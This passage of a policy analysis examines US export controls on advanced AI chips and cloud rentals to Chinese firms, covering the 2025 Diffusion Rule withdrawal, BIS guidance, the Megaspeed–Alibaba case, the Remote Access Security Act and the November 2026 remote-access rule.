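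The ban on training applied to VEUs wherever their chips were. An American universal VEU could not have trained such a model for a Chinese customer even in Virginia, on chips that had never left the country. For an American provider without VEU status, only the red flag applied. BIS thus gained some influence over domestic data centres, which export law would otherwise hardly reach, because their owners also wanted to build abroad.

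VEUs could still rent any number of chips to a Chinese company for running a finished model. The conditions expressly allowed this, and under them BIS would prohibit it only if equivalent restrictions applied to data centres in the United States. A Chinese company could also rent chips to train a model below the threshold, unless BIS had added a stricter condition to a particular licence or national VEU approval.

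The rule had no counterpart to the reseller provisions of the 2024 proposal. No condition required a data centre to make its resellers identify their customers, and a national VEU's customer list would normally include the first reseller but not that reseller's customers. The requirement that an operator have VEU status might have covered some middlemen, but BIS did not explain what counted as an operator. A reseller that only provided logins probably would not have counted, since someone else ran the machines.

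### The A-B-C-D chain under the rule

Suppose A is a national VEU in Malaysia, B and C are resellers in Singapore, and D is an AI company from Beijing. As before, B rents a thousand H100s from A, C rents fifty of them, and D rents eight for a weekend.

A's standard conditions don't prevent this, because even a year of using all of B's chips would leave D below the threshold. D could also rent directly from A, without B and C, and A would only have to put D's name on the half-yearly list. Using a reseller would keep D's name off that list.

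The result is different if D wants to train one of the largest models. If it rents 20,000 H100s through C and B, and the chips average 40 percent of their full speed, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about five months, and A would have broken its conditions. The ban applies even when A's customer has passed the computing power on to somebody else. It also covers training "in whole or in part", so D could not avoid it by splitting the work equally between A's data centre and another.

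A would have a good chance of noticing. It could see that B's 20,000 chips had worked together for months, which Heim and colleagues considered a likely sign of a large training run. A also had to do "end user due diligence", so it could hardly ignore this. But it would have to get D's name from B, which would have to get it from C, and neither reseller had promised BIS anything. C could lie, or say that its customer was a shell company in Seoul.

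A would be wise to put the ban into its contract with B, require B to do the same with C, and reserve the right to switch off the chips. BIS had not told A to do this, but A could lose its VEU status if D finished the model. That risk gave A a better reason to look beyond its direct customer than the 2024 proposal would have, under which A could mostly wait for evidence. The risk arose only with very large jobs, so A had no similar reason to identify someone who had rented eight chips.

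### The arguments for and against the rule

In its case for the rule, BIS first argued that companies were already getting around the controls, citing press reports that Chinese firms had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. A licence requirement limited to certain countries gives BIS little information about the others, and a smuggler can choose whichever country BIS watches least. BIS argued that a worldwide requirement would let it see where the chips were and who was using them.

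The argument also depends on scale, because training the largest models takes thousands of chips in one place for months, and few companies can build a site that large. BIS could therefore concentrate on large clusters and leave smaller buyers mostly alone. The limits would keep most of the largest clusters in the United States and partner countries, while people elsewhere could still use the finished models over the internet. Data-centre companies would enforce part of the policy because they had far more to lose than a customer using a false name.

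Harithas (2025), writing for the Washington think tank CSIS, credited the rule with closing gaps in cloud access and protecting model weights as well as hardware. This overstates the effect on cloud access, because the rule closed the gap only for the largest training runs. A Chinese company could still have rented large numbers of chips to serve its users or to train any model that required fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

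Harithas also described damage to allies and partners, and the list of countries shows why they might have been angry. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the partner group. A French company could buy chips freely for Paris but needed a licence or VEU status to send more than a small number to its data centre in Warsaw, although both cities are in the EU's single market. Poland, a NATO member, had the same allowance as countries with no American alliance.

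American industry groups mostly objected on commercial grounds. According to Export Compliance Daily, CCIA, which had also opposed the 2024 proposal, said the rule would probably make American companies less competitive and could help the rivals it was meant to hold back. The Information Technology Industry Council urged the incoming Trump administration to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, which makes many of the chips it covered, also objected. All of them had money at stake, but their argument does not depend on that. A country that can't buy enough American chips has a reason to look for other suppliers, and once it has built its data centres around Chinese chips, BIS can no longer attach conditions to them.

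This objection is stronger the sooner other suppliers could have offered enough good chips. If that was years away, most buyers would have accepted the limits, and BIS would have gained a detailed picture of the world's AI data centres with only modest downsides. If it was going to happen soon, the rule would have pushed away customers whom the United States could otherwise have influenced. Because BIS dropped the rule before the compliance date, there is no record of how many buyers would have switched.

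I think the more damaging objection is that the rule put its burdens in odd places.

A Polish university hospital that wanted more than 1,699 H100s in a year would have needed a licence, while a Beijing company could have rented twice that number from a validated end user (VEU) to run its chatbot. BIS could have defended this by arguing, as Egan and Heim had in 2023, that a provider can switch off a rented chip but not a sold one. But that defence works best when the provider knows who is renting, and the rule required much less information about tenants than about chips.

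The National Foreign Trade Council, another business group, said in Export Compliance Daily that its members supported the security aims but were "deeply concerned" about how BIS had made the rule. The export control statute lets BIS issue rules without first seeking public comment, so the complaint was weaker as a legal objection than as a policy one. BIS did invite comments, but the deadline was 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying. A company could have reported a mistake in the limits, but BIS would have had little or no time to correct it before the limits applied.

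## The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule and eighteen months without a replacement

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

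The diplomatic complaint is easy to believe, given how the rule treated Poland and Switzerland. The department gave no figures for the harm to innovation. It also did not discuss the rule's main limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, a ban on training the largest models for them in approved data centres. Withdrawing the rule would end that ban too.

The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. An agency normally repeals a regulation by publishing another one, and BIS said only that it planned to do this and would issue a replacement later. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the department as having "initiated" a rescission. In the meantime, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion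 Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that the text of the EAR had not changed, because BIS had not yet published the formal notice, but suggests that companies were for practical purposes back under the rules from before January 2025.

An American distributor that wanted to sell 3,000 H100s to a company in Warsaw that June would have needed a licence under the printed regulation, because the order was too large for the yearly exception. Kessler's instruction would have let it ship the chips without one. That was probably safe, but the distributor would have been relying on an instruction to BIS's own staff, which a later official could have withdrawn.

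### When a seller had to care about a data centre's customers

BIS issued three pieces of guidance on the same day. It warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips, explained in a policy statement (BIS, 2025) when the export rules might apply to cloud providers that train AI models for Chinese companies, and advised sellers on how to spot smugglers.

The policy statement relied on older end-use controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, these "catch-all" controls require a licence for any item, and for support by a US person, when there is knowledge that it may serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS now gave notice that training an AI model could fall under them. It described three situations:

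| Who acts | What they do | What they know about the training |
|---|---|---|
| A seller | Sends advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider or another party | The provider will train models for companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Someone transferring chips that a cloud provider already holds | Changes their end use or end user within the same country | The recipient will train models for such companies |
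| A US person | Provides support or performs a service | The work may help to train models for such companies |

In each case, a party that knew a Chinese customer was training a model could need a licence only if it also knew that the finished model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

In the running example, this guidance requires no licence if a distributor sells chips to the Malaysian data centre A knowing that the Beijing AI company D will use them to train a shopping assistant. The distributor does need a licence if it knows that D has a contract to train a model for a Chinese military intelligence agency. If the distributor has never heard of the contract but D advertises it on its website, the answer depends on whether the distributor was aware of a high probability that D would do such work. BIS warned sellers against deliberately avoiding such information.

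Most real cases would be harder than these. A company can sell the same general-purpose model to shops, universities and an intelligence agency, and the distributor has to decide whether to make the sale before the model exists. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* told American manufacturers to expect BIS to bring cases based on what they should have recognised as highly probable. That threat could have made sellers cautious about any data centre with large Chinese customers, but it gave them little help in deciding which sales were legal.

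BIS also came closer than before to treating a rental as a transfer. It applied the rules on in-country transfers to chips "already in the possession of" cloud providers. If a new tenant counts as a new end user, the provider might need a licence merely to rent its machines to that tenant. But BIS referred to a "transferee", which suggests somebody who receives the chips. It did not settle the question, although it called the statement an update to its earlier advisory opinions. On either reading, the licence requirement still depended on a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

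BIS's press release that day described the guidance as a warning about both training and running Chinese AI models, but the policy statement covers only training. The older controls could still apply to a military agency that ran a trained model on rented chips, but BIS had not explained how.

BIS could act without proving any of this. It warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support such purposes, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Companies on the list cannot receive items subject to the EAR without a licence, which BIS often refuses. For a data centre that planned to buy more American chips, listing was a more practical threat than a fine.

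### Red flags and large data centres

In BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the bureau listed eleven red flags. Most of them describe buyers that may be fronts for smugglers:

- The buyer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or it received some and then bought many more.
- It gives a home address and no other site, for more chips than one person would use.
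- It has little or no presence online, or there are suspicious differences between its website in English and in another language.
- The seller cannot find out where the chips will go, or where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The chips are going to a freight forwarder, mail centre or other business that would not normally need them.
- The buyer has the same address as a company on a US government blacklist, or a similar one.
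- The supposed user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The buyer's address is in a country where advanced chips need a licence.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
- A buyer that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China.

The red flags about a buyer's history were too broad to be very useful. A company that bought no AI chips before October 2022 raised one flag, and a company that bought some and then expanded raised another. During an AI boom, almost every growing buyer would raise one or the other. The red flag about buildings is more useful, because a company that has ordered a thousand servers without the electricity to run them must be planning to send them elsewhere.

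Only the last red flag concerned tenants. BIS also recommended that sellers ask cloud providers for a written assurance about training, which covered a different set of customers and uses:

| Part of the guidance | Headquarters of the customer | Use of the chips | Must the purpose be military intelligence or weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement | Macau or any D:5 country | Training | Yes |
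| Red flag about users | China | Any use | No |
| Recommended assurance | Macau or any D:5 country | Training | No |

A Malaysian provider that openly rented chips to a Chinese bank to run the bank's chatbot would have raised a red flag without breaking the law. The chip seller could investigate, find no military use, and go ahead with the sale. It could also decide the customer was not worth the risk, and BIS would then have discouraged a rental it had not prohibited.

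BIS recommended other checks on new customers, including when the company was incorporated, who owned it, and whether its business matched the order. It told sellers to obtain a statement of the end user and end use. A data centre should confirm in writing that it could run the servers, and ideally the seller would visit it or hire an independent auditor.

BIS said that data centres with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced servers deserved "additional scrutiny" because they could offer enough chips to train large models. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts could power roughly a thousand of them, or 8,000 chips, before allowing for cooling. At 40 percent of full speed, those chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model, so the figure is a sensible starting point. But BIS did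 not explain what the scrutiny should involve. The test also applies to one site at a time, so a customer could avoid it by renting from several smaller sites, at least for work that does not require all the chips to be close together.

The guidance also included a clause about chains of customers, which the 2024 proposal lacked. In the clause BIS suggested, a buyer would promise to comply with the EAR and pass the same requirements on to its own customers. In the running example, A would bind B, B would bind C, and C would bind D. However, the promise covered later re-exports and transfers of items. If renting is not a transfer, B could pass the clause on as required and nobody would have to identify D.

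These checks were all voluntary. BIS asked companies to consider adding them to their existing procedures. Ignoring them would not itself break a rule, but BIS might later use an obvious unanswered question as evidence of what the seller knew.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary

The best-documented example of how this market worked is Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded by Alice Huang in 2023 that bought Nvidia hardware and rented out computing power in Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

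Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, gives the total in Singapore dollars. The approvals include customer deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as equipment orders, so the total may count the same hardware more than once and should not be read as the value of the chips Megaspeed owned.

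One of Megaspeed's suppliers was Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur. The US government had blacklisted Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for the Chinese military. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions an $804 million order from an Inspur-linked supplier, evidently Aivres, for hardware built around Nvidia's GB300. Buying from a server maker put another company between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

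The largest known customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Apex dates from July 2023 and that its immediate parent is a Cayman Islands holding company. Its ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, is also a Cayman company but has its headquarters in China, so Apex would have needed a licence under the 2023 rule to buy advanced chips.

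Apex appears in the records as a customer for computing power. One entry shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another shows a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both entries record amendments to an existing agreement to supply computing power. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) adds that the agreements covered capacity through 2028 and Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries had about $300 million of cloud contracts with each other.

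The links look like this:

| Link | Evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Aivres, apparently, to Megaspeed | Order for GB300 hardware | $804 million |
| Between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries | Cloud-service agreements | About $300 million |
| Megaspeed to Apex | Deposit for 615 systems | $2.12 billion |
| Megaspeed to Apex | Order for 440 Blackwell systems | $1.52 billion |
| Apex to the people using the chips | Not in the records | Unknown |

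The reports give the number of systems but not the number of chips. Both entries work out at about $3.45 million per system, which would fit the price of one of Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were these racks and the two entries do not overlap, Apex had arranged access to about 76,000 chips. At roughly 120 kilowatts each, the racks would need more than 125 megawatts, over twelve times the level at which BIS had told sellers to check more carefully.

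On paper, this is a case of nested hosting. A Malaysian subsidiary could hold the machines and sell computing to its Singapore sister company, which could sell it to Apex, which could supply other parts of Alibaba or outside customers. The contracts between the subsidiaries would fit that arrangement, although the reports do not establish which machines they covered. The documents are strong evidence that a Chinese company paid for access abroad, but AsiaOne reports that they do not identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies logged in remotely.

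The Apex case also shows a weakness in the May 2025 guidance. Sellers were supposed to find out where a buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered, but the red flag about a cloud provider's users mentioned only the users' own headquarters. Megaspeed could have argued that Apex was a Singapore company and given the assurance. A seller that wanted the order might not have asked who owned Apex, though a careful one would have.

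### What the companies said and what was lawful

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has stood by its statement of 23 December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected or reviewed its operations over six months, and that there was no evidence of illegal chip transfers. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces the statement's main points. Nvidia also said that the claims of diversion had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked".

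US authorities have not cleared Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the official documents, gives the timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, while Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected a site and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The post found no report of charges against Megaspeed as of 24 November.

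An inspection can show whether the servers are still in Malaysia, but not who has been logging in to them. Before November 2026, most possible users could have rented them legally. Megaspeed could therefore be right that inspectors found no smuggled chips, even if Chinese companies were using all the servers.

Shipping the chips to China without the required licence would be illegal regardless of the terms of the rental contracts. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, which is different from renting machines in Malaysia. The records that Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware reaching China.

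It is harder to tell whether the deals with Apex were lawful. A Chinese-owned company could lawfully rent chips that somebody else had bought, provided nobody involved knew of a prohibited purpose or user, but it could not avoid the licence requirement by having somebody else buy the chips for it. Apex paid very large deposits. Corporate records that Liang describes also show that in June 2024 Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security for certain obligations.

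A defender of the deal could point out that large customers often pay in advance and naturally want security when they hand over billions of dollars, and that the agreements supplied capacity for a limited period, as a rental would. A critic could argue that Apex had put up the money and taken a claim on equipment, so Megaspeed was little more than its purchasing agent. The public evidence does not settle this. It would help to know whether the pledged equipment included advanced chips and what happened to it if Megaspeed failed to deliver. If Apex could take the chips, it would presumably have needed a licence.

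On 23 November 2026, BIS added Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that any diversion had occurred. BIS had threatened this kind of action in May 2025. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous, said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues. Neither Alibaba nor Megaspeed answered Reuters' questions about the internal records.

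Nvidia told Reuters that its policy was to comply with export controls and follow the government's lists of prohibited customers. That policy would not have stopped sales to Megaspeed until BIS listed the company in November 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months earlier, after Commerce asked for its records. Nvidia also said that it was finishing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to that company.

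### The Remote Access Security Act

Before the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, members of Congress had already begun trying to give BIS clearer authority over rentals. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, and the House debated it on 12 January 2026. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Lawler argued that export controls on physical goods do not apply to remote access, so the Chinese Communist Party could use American technology through the cloud. Representative Bill Huizenga said that if China can't buy a technology, it shouldn't be able to rent it.

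The bill would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The version that the House passed, in U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines it by several conditions:

1. A foreign person uses an item that is subject to American export jurisdiction.
2. The person reaches the item over a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's location.
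3. The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
4. The secretary of commerce has determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

D's rental from A would easily meet the first three conditions. Once the secretary had made the determination, BIS could require a licence without showing that anyone knew of a weapons programme, whether D was training a model or running one.

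The bill would also have let BIS regulate remote access to chips inside the United States. A chip in Virginia is subject to American jurisdiction, so a Beijing company that connected to it from China would be gaining remote access even though nothing had left the country. Because the bill covered anyone who provides remote access, BIS could have written rules for foreign resellers such as B and C as well as for A. Under the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal, BIS would have had to control these resellers mainly through A's contract.

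The word "negligent" is awkward, because it is hard to see how D could rent eight chips through carelessness. The drafters presumably meant providers that fail to check who their customers are. If so, A could face a civil penalty for careless checks, even without the knowledge that BIS had to show under the May 2025 guidance. The bill expressly left the standard for criminal liability unchanged. It did not specify what a provider would have to ask, how long to keep records, or how far down a chain of resellers to look.

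The Remote Access Security Act listed no countries and applied to any "foreign person", so BIS could have used it against a customer in Britain. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a supporter, nonetheless told the House that remote access meant access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The bill would only have given BIS the authority to write rules, with no deadline, but FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, claims it would mean foreign adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled American technology. BIS would have had to keep two congressional committees informed about the risks and economic effects of its plans, but would not have needed their approval.

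Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, supported the bill and blamed President Trump for the gap, saying that withdrawing the Diffusion Rule had left no clear safeguards against remote access. BIS had indeed not replaced the rule with anything comparable, but Amo overstated the protection it had offered, since it had restricted little beyond the largest training runs.

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0, and the House passed it by 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. No one spoke against the bill in the debate. It was probably easier to support because it was flexible. It did not require a broad ban, which Egan and Heim had argued against in 2023, and BIS could have used it to demand identity checks or to license only the largest rentals.

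The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. On 12 November 2026, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) still described the bill as having passed the House, and reported that Chinese AI companies were worried about losing access to Nvidia's most powerful chips. Unless the Senate passes the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

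### Other changes in 2026

After BIS relaxed its licensing policy for some chips in January 2026, a Chinese company that obtained a licence could install them in China. More powerful chips were still under a presumption of denial, so the company had the same reason as before to rent those abroad.

In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). This could help with the privacy-law problem BSA had raised about the 2024 proposal. Gottheimer said companies needed legal clarity before they could report.

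A voluntary report is most useful when a provider already suspects a customer and wants to act. The bill would do little about a provider that earns billions from a customer and would rather not ask who is behind it. It was also aimed at American cloud companies, so it would probably not have affected a contract between Megaspeed and Apex, both in Singapore.

On 15 November 2026, eighteen months after promising a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, BIS released its own rule on remote access to advanced chips without waiting for Congress (BIS, 2026). The timing may cause it trouble in court, because a company challenging the rule could quote Lawler, who had told the House ten months earlier that existing law did not cover remote access. BIS could reply that he was arguing for his own bill, and that a member's speech does not decide what an older statute means.

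## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, when it appeared in the Federal Register. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule runs to 132 pages and that BIS put it into force without first asking for comments, citing its powers under the 2018 export control law. BIS says that it did not write the rule and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council did. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

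The authorship probably reflects a quarrel inside the administration. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented computing power to Alibaba's subsidiary. President Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026).

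### What needs a licence

The main provision is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into certain data centres. The control covers data centres where a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country will have "direct or indirect access" to a large amount of computing power. The amount must exceed 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

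The data centre can be in any foreign country. Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. A data centre in Norway is covered if it rents to a Beijing company or to that company's Singapore subsidiary. Some early reports, including Johnson's article, wrongly placed the covered data centres in the embargoed countries.

The customer's purpose matters much less than before. Under the May 2025 guidance, a seller needed a licence only if it knew that a Chinese customer's model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. Section 744.24 has no such condition, so it covers a shopping website's chatbot as well as a model for the army. The section also covers running a finished model, which the Diffusion Rule expressly allowed approved data centres to do for Chinese customers.

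The licence requirement still applies to moving or transferring chips, and BIS did not declare that renting out a computer is an export. The customers who rent the chips matter because they determine what the chips are for. The rule changes nothing for a provider that rents ordinary servers to a Chinese company, or for one that rents out a small number of AI chips.

BIS will review applications case by case, which gives applicants very little indication of their chances. For the most powerful chips, this is still more lenient than the policy on sales to Chinese companies, where BIS presumes that it will deny a licence. A Malaysian data centre might therefore get permission to rent Alibaba the same chips that Alibaba could not get permission to buy. This makes some sense because, as Egan and Heim argued in 2023, a provider can switch off a rented chip.

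### How many chips make 12 million TPP

An H100 counts for 15,832 TPP, so a data centre can give Chinese companies access to at most 757 of them without crossing the threshold. For servers with eight chips each, the limit is 94 servers.

It takes fewer of the more recent chips to reach the threshold. In its January rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) placed Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X below 21,000 TPP. Nvidia's GB200 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives 40,000 TPP. The GB300 is fastest at 4 bits, where it performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second, which gives 60,000 TPP.

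| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 757 |
| A chip at 21,000 TPP, just above the MI325X | 21,000 | 571 |
| Nvidia GB200 | About 40,000 | About 300 |
| Nvidia GB300 | About 60,000 | About 200 |

Nvidia sells GB200s and GB300s in racks of 72 chips. It takes five racks of GB200s or three racks of GB300s to exceed the threshold.

This threshold is low by the standards of earlier measures. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary company in Warsaw buy each year without a licence. Ninety-four H100 servers draw a little under a megawatt, but in May 2025 BIS told sellers to look more closely at sites with at least ten megawatts. At 40 percent of full speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model.

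BIS says it wants to stop the use of chips on a scale suitable "for training or running" advanced models. A cluster just over the threshold could not train one of the largest models in a useful time, but it could train a smaller one or run a finished one for many users. A low threshold also makes it harder to get around the rule by renting a little from each of several providers. The deals that prompted the rule were far above the threshold. If Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, did arrange access to 76,000 Blackwell chips, that was at least 250 times the threshold.

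The threshold of 12 million TPP will probably become stricter over time, because fewer chips fit under it as chips get faster. Fixed thresholds for training, by contrast, become too lenient as methods improve. The limit allowed 757 of Nvidia's best chips from 2022 but allows only about 200 GB300s, and it will allow about 100 chips of the next generation if their speed doubles. Unless BIS raises the figure, a licence requirement aimed at large clusters will eventually apply to a couple of racks.

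### What counts towards the total

TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long they run. On its face, the rule's threshold is exceeded by a data centre that gives a Chinese company 800 H100s for a weekend, but not by one that gives it 700 for three years, although the second arrangement provides several hundred times as much computing. Egan and Heim had proposed counting chip-hours. Counting chips is simpler and lets a seller judge a contract before anyone has used the machines, but it is a rather poor guide to what a customer could do with them.

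A data centre may reach the threshold of 12 million TPP only if its Chinese customers are counted together. If twenty unrelated Chinese companies each rent 40 H100s, none comes close to the threshold, but together they have 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP. BIS's explanation refers in one place to access for "an entity" and elsewhere to computing power for "companies". Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as applying to access at a data centre by companies, in the plural. The word "aggregate" in the rule's measure also suggests counting customers together, so an operator would be wise to do so.

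The provider must also add up the computing power at linked sites. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links are enough, so the buildings do not have to be close together. Suppose A has halls in Johor and Kuala Lumpur and gives a Beijing customer 500 H100s in each. If A runs the halls separately, each provides 7.9 million TPP and neither crosses the threshold. If A's software moves jobs to whichever hall is less busy, the halls count as one data centre with a total of 15.8 million TPP.

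Large cloud companies generally connect their sites this way so that a service keeps running when one building fails, but small hosts often do not. The test could therefore burden a well-engineered cloud more than a group of unconnected halls with the same owner and number of chips.

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. In a shared pool of 5,000 chips, a Chinese customer that normally uses 300 might be able to use 2,000 when other demand is low, and the operator would have trouble showing that the customer's access stayed below the threshold. Giving that customer its own 300 chips avoids the problem because it cannot use more than those.

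### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception matters a lot to the large Chinese internet companies, several of which run shops or video apps worldwide. It is also hard to enforce, because a recommender runs on the same chips as a chatbot, and a provider that cannot see the customer's code or data has trouble telling the two apart. Alibaba, for example, runs online shops and develops large AI models. If it rented 5,000 chips for recommendations and used 2,000 of them at night to train a language model, the provider might see only that the machines were busy. In practice the provider would have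 to rely on a written promise from the customer and any checks it could persuade the customer to accept.

### When a data centre changes its customers

A control that applied only to the original sale of chips would be easy to avoid, because a data centre can keep the same chips for years while its customers change. It could buy the chips when all its customers were Japanese and sign up a Beijing company the following month.

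Section 744.24 treats a change of customers as a new event. If a data centre starts providing a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies after the chips have arrived, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

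BIS now treats a switch from other uses to serving Chinese companies above the threshold as a change of end use that needs a licence. It had never clearly applied the definition of an in-country transfer to tenants, and it still has not said that every new tenant is a new end user.

The rule also removes an allowance that might have helped some operators. Under the *de minimis* rule, export law normally leaves a foreign-made product alone if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, often up to 25 percent. If a Japanese company builds a $100 million computer that contains $20 million of American AI chips, the American share is 20 percent, so the computer could ordinarily fall outside the EAR when its owner re-exports it. Under section 744.24, the chips stay under control even inside the foreign machine. Morrison Foerster adds that a re-exporter loses the allowance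 when there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain, so what another firm knows could matter.

The control covers the main categories of AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

### The 90 days for existing services

Many data centres were already renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. If they want to continue, they have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. An operator that applies in late January may be too late, because it needs BIS's approval by the deadline.

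BIS says that a data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", but this description of the consequences oddly omits fines and prosecution. The likely reason is that an operator may have bought its chips lawfully, signed a Chinese customer in 2025 and changed nothing since. It would then not have exported or transferred anything that could require a licence. BIS can still refuse it more chips or put it on the Entity List. That would be a serious punishment for an operator with expansion plans, but it might be bearable for one that has already bought all the chips it needs, at least until they are obsolete.

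A separate 30-day allowance protects qualifying shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect.

### Applying the rule to A, B, C and D

In the running example, A is a Malaysian company that bought its H100s before the rule. B, a Singaporean company, rents a thousand of them from A. C rents fifty of those from B, and D, an AI company from Beijing, rents eight from C for a weekend.

D's eight chips come to 126,656 TPP, about 1 percent of the threshold. Nobody needs a licence on D's account, and the result would be the same if D rented directly from A and gave its real name. The picture changes when more of B's thousand chips reach Chinese companies:

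| Who uses B's chips | Access for Chinese companies | Does section 744.24 require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| D uses eight, and nobody else is Chinese | 0.13 million TPP | No |
| All fifty of C's chips go to Chinese companies | 0.79 million | No |
| D rents 800 through C and B | 12.7 million | Yes, if the responsible party has knowledge |
| Twenty Chinese companies rent 40 each through C and B | 12.7 million | Probably the same |
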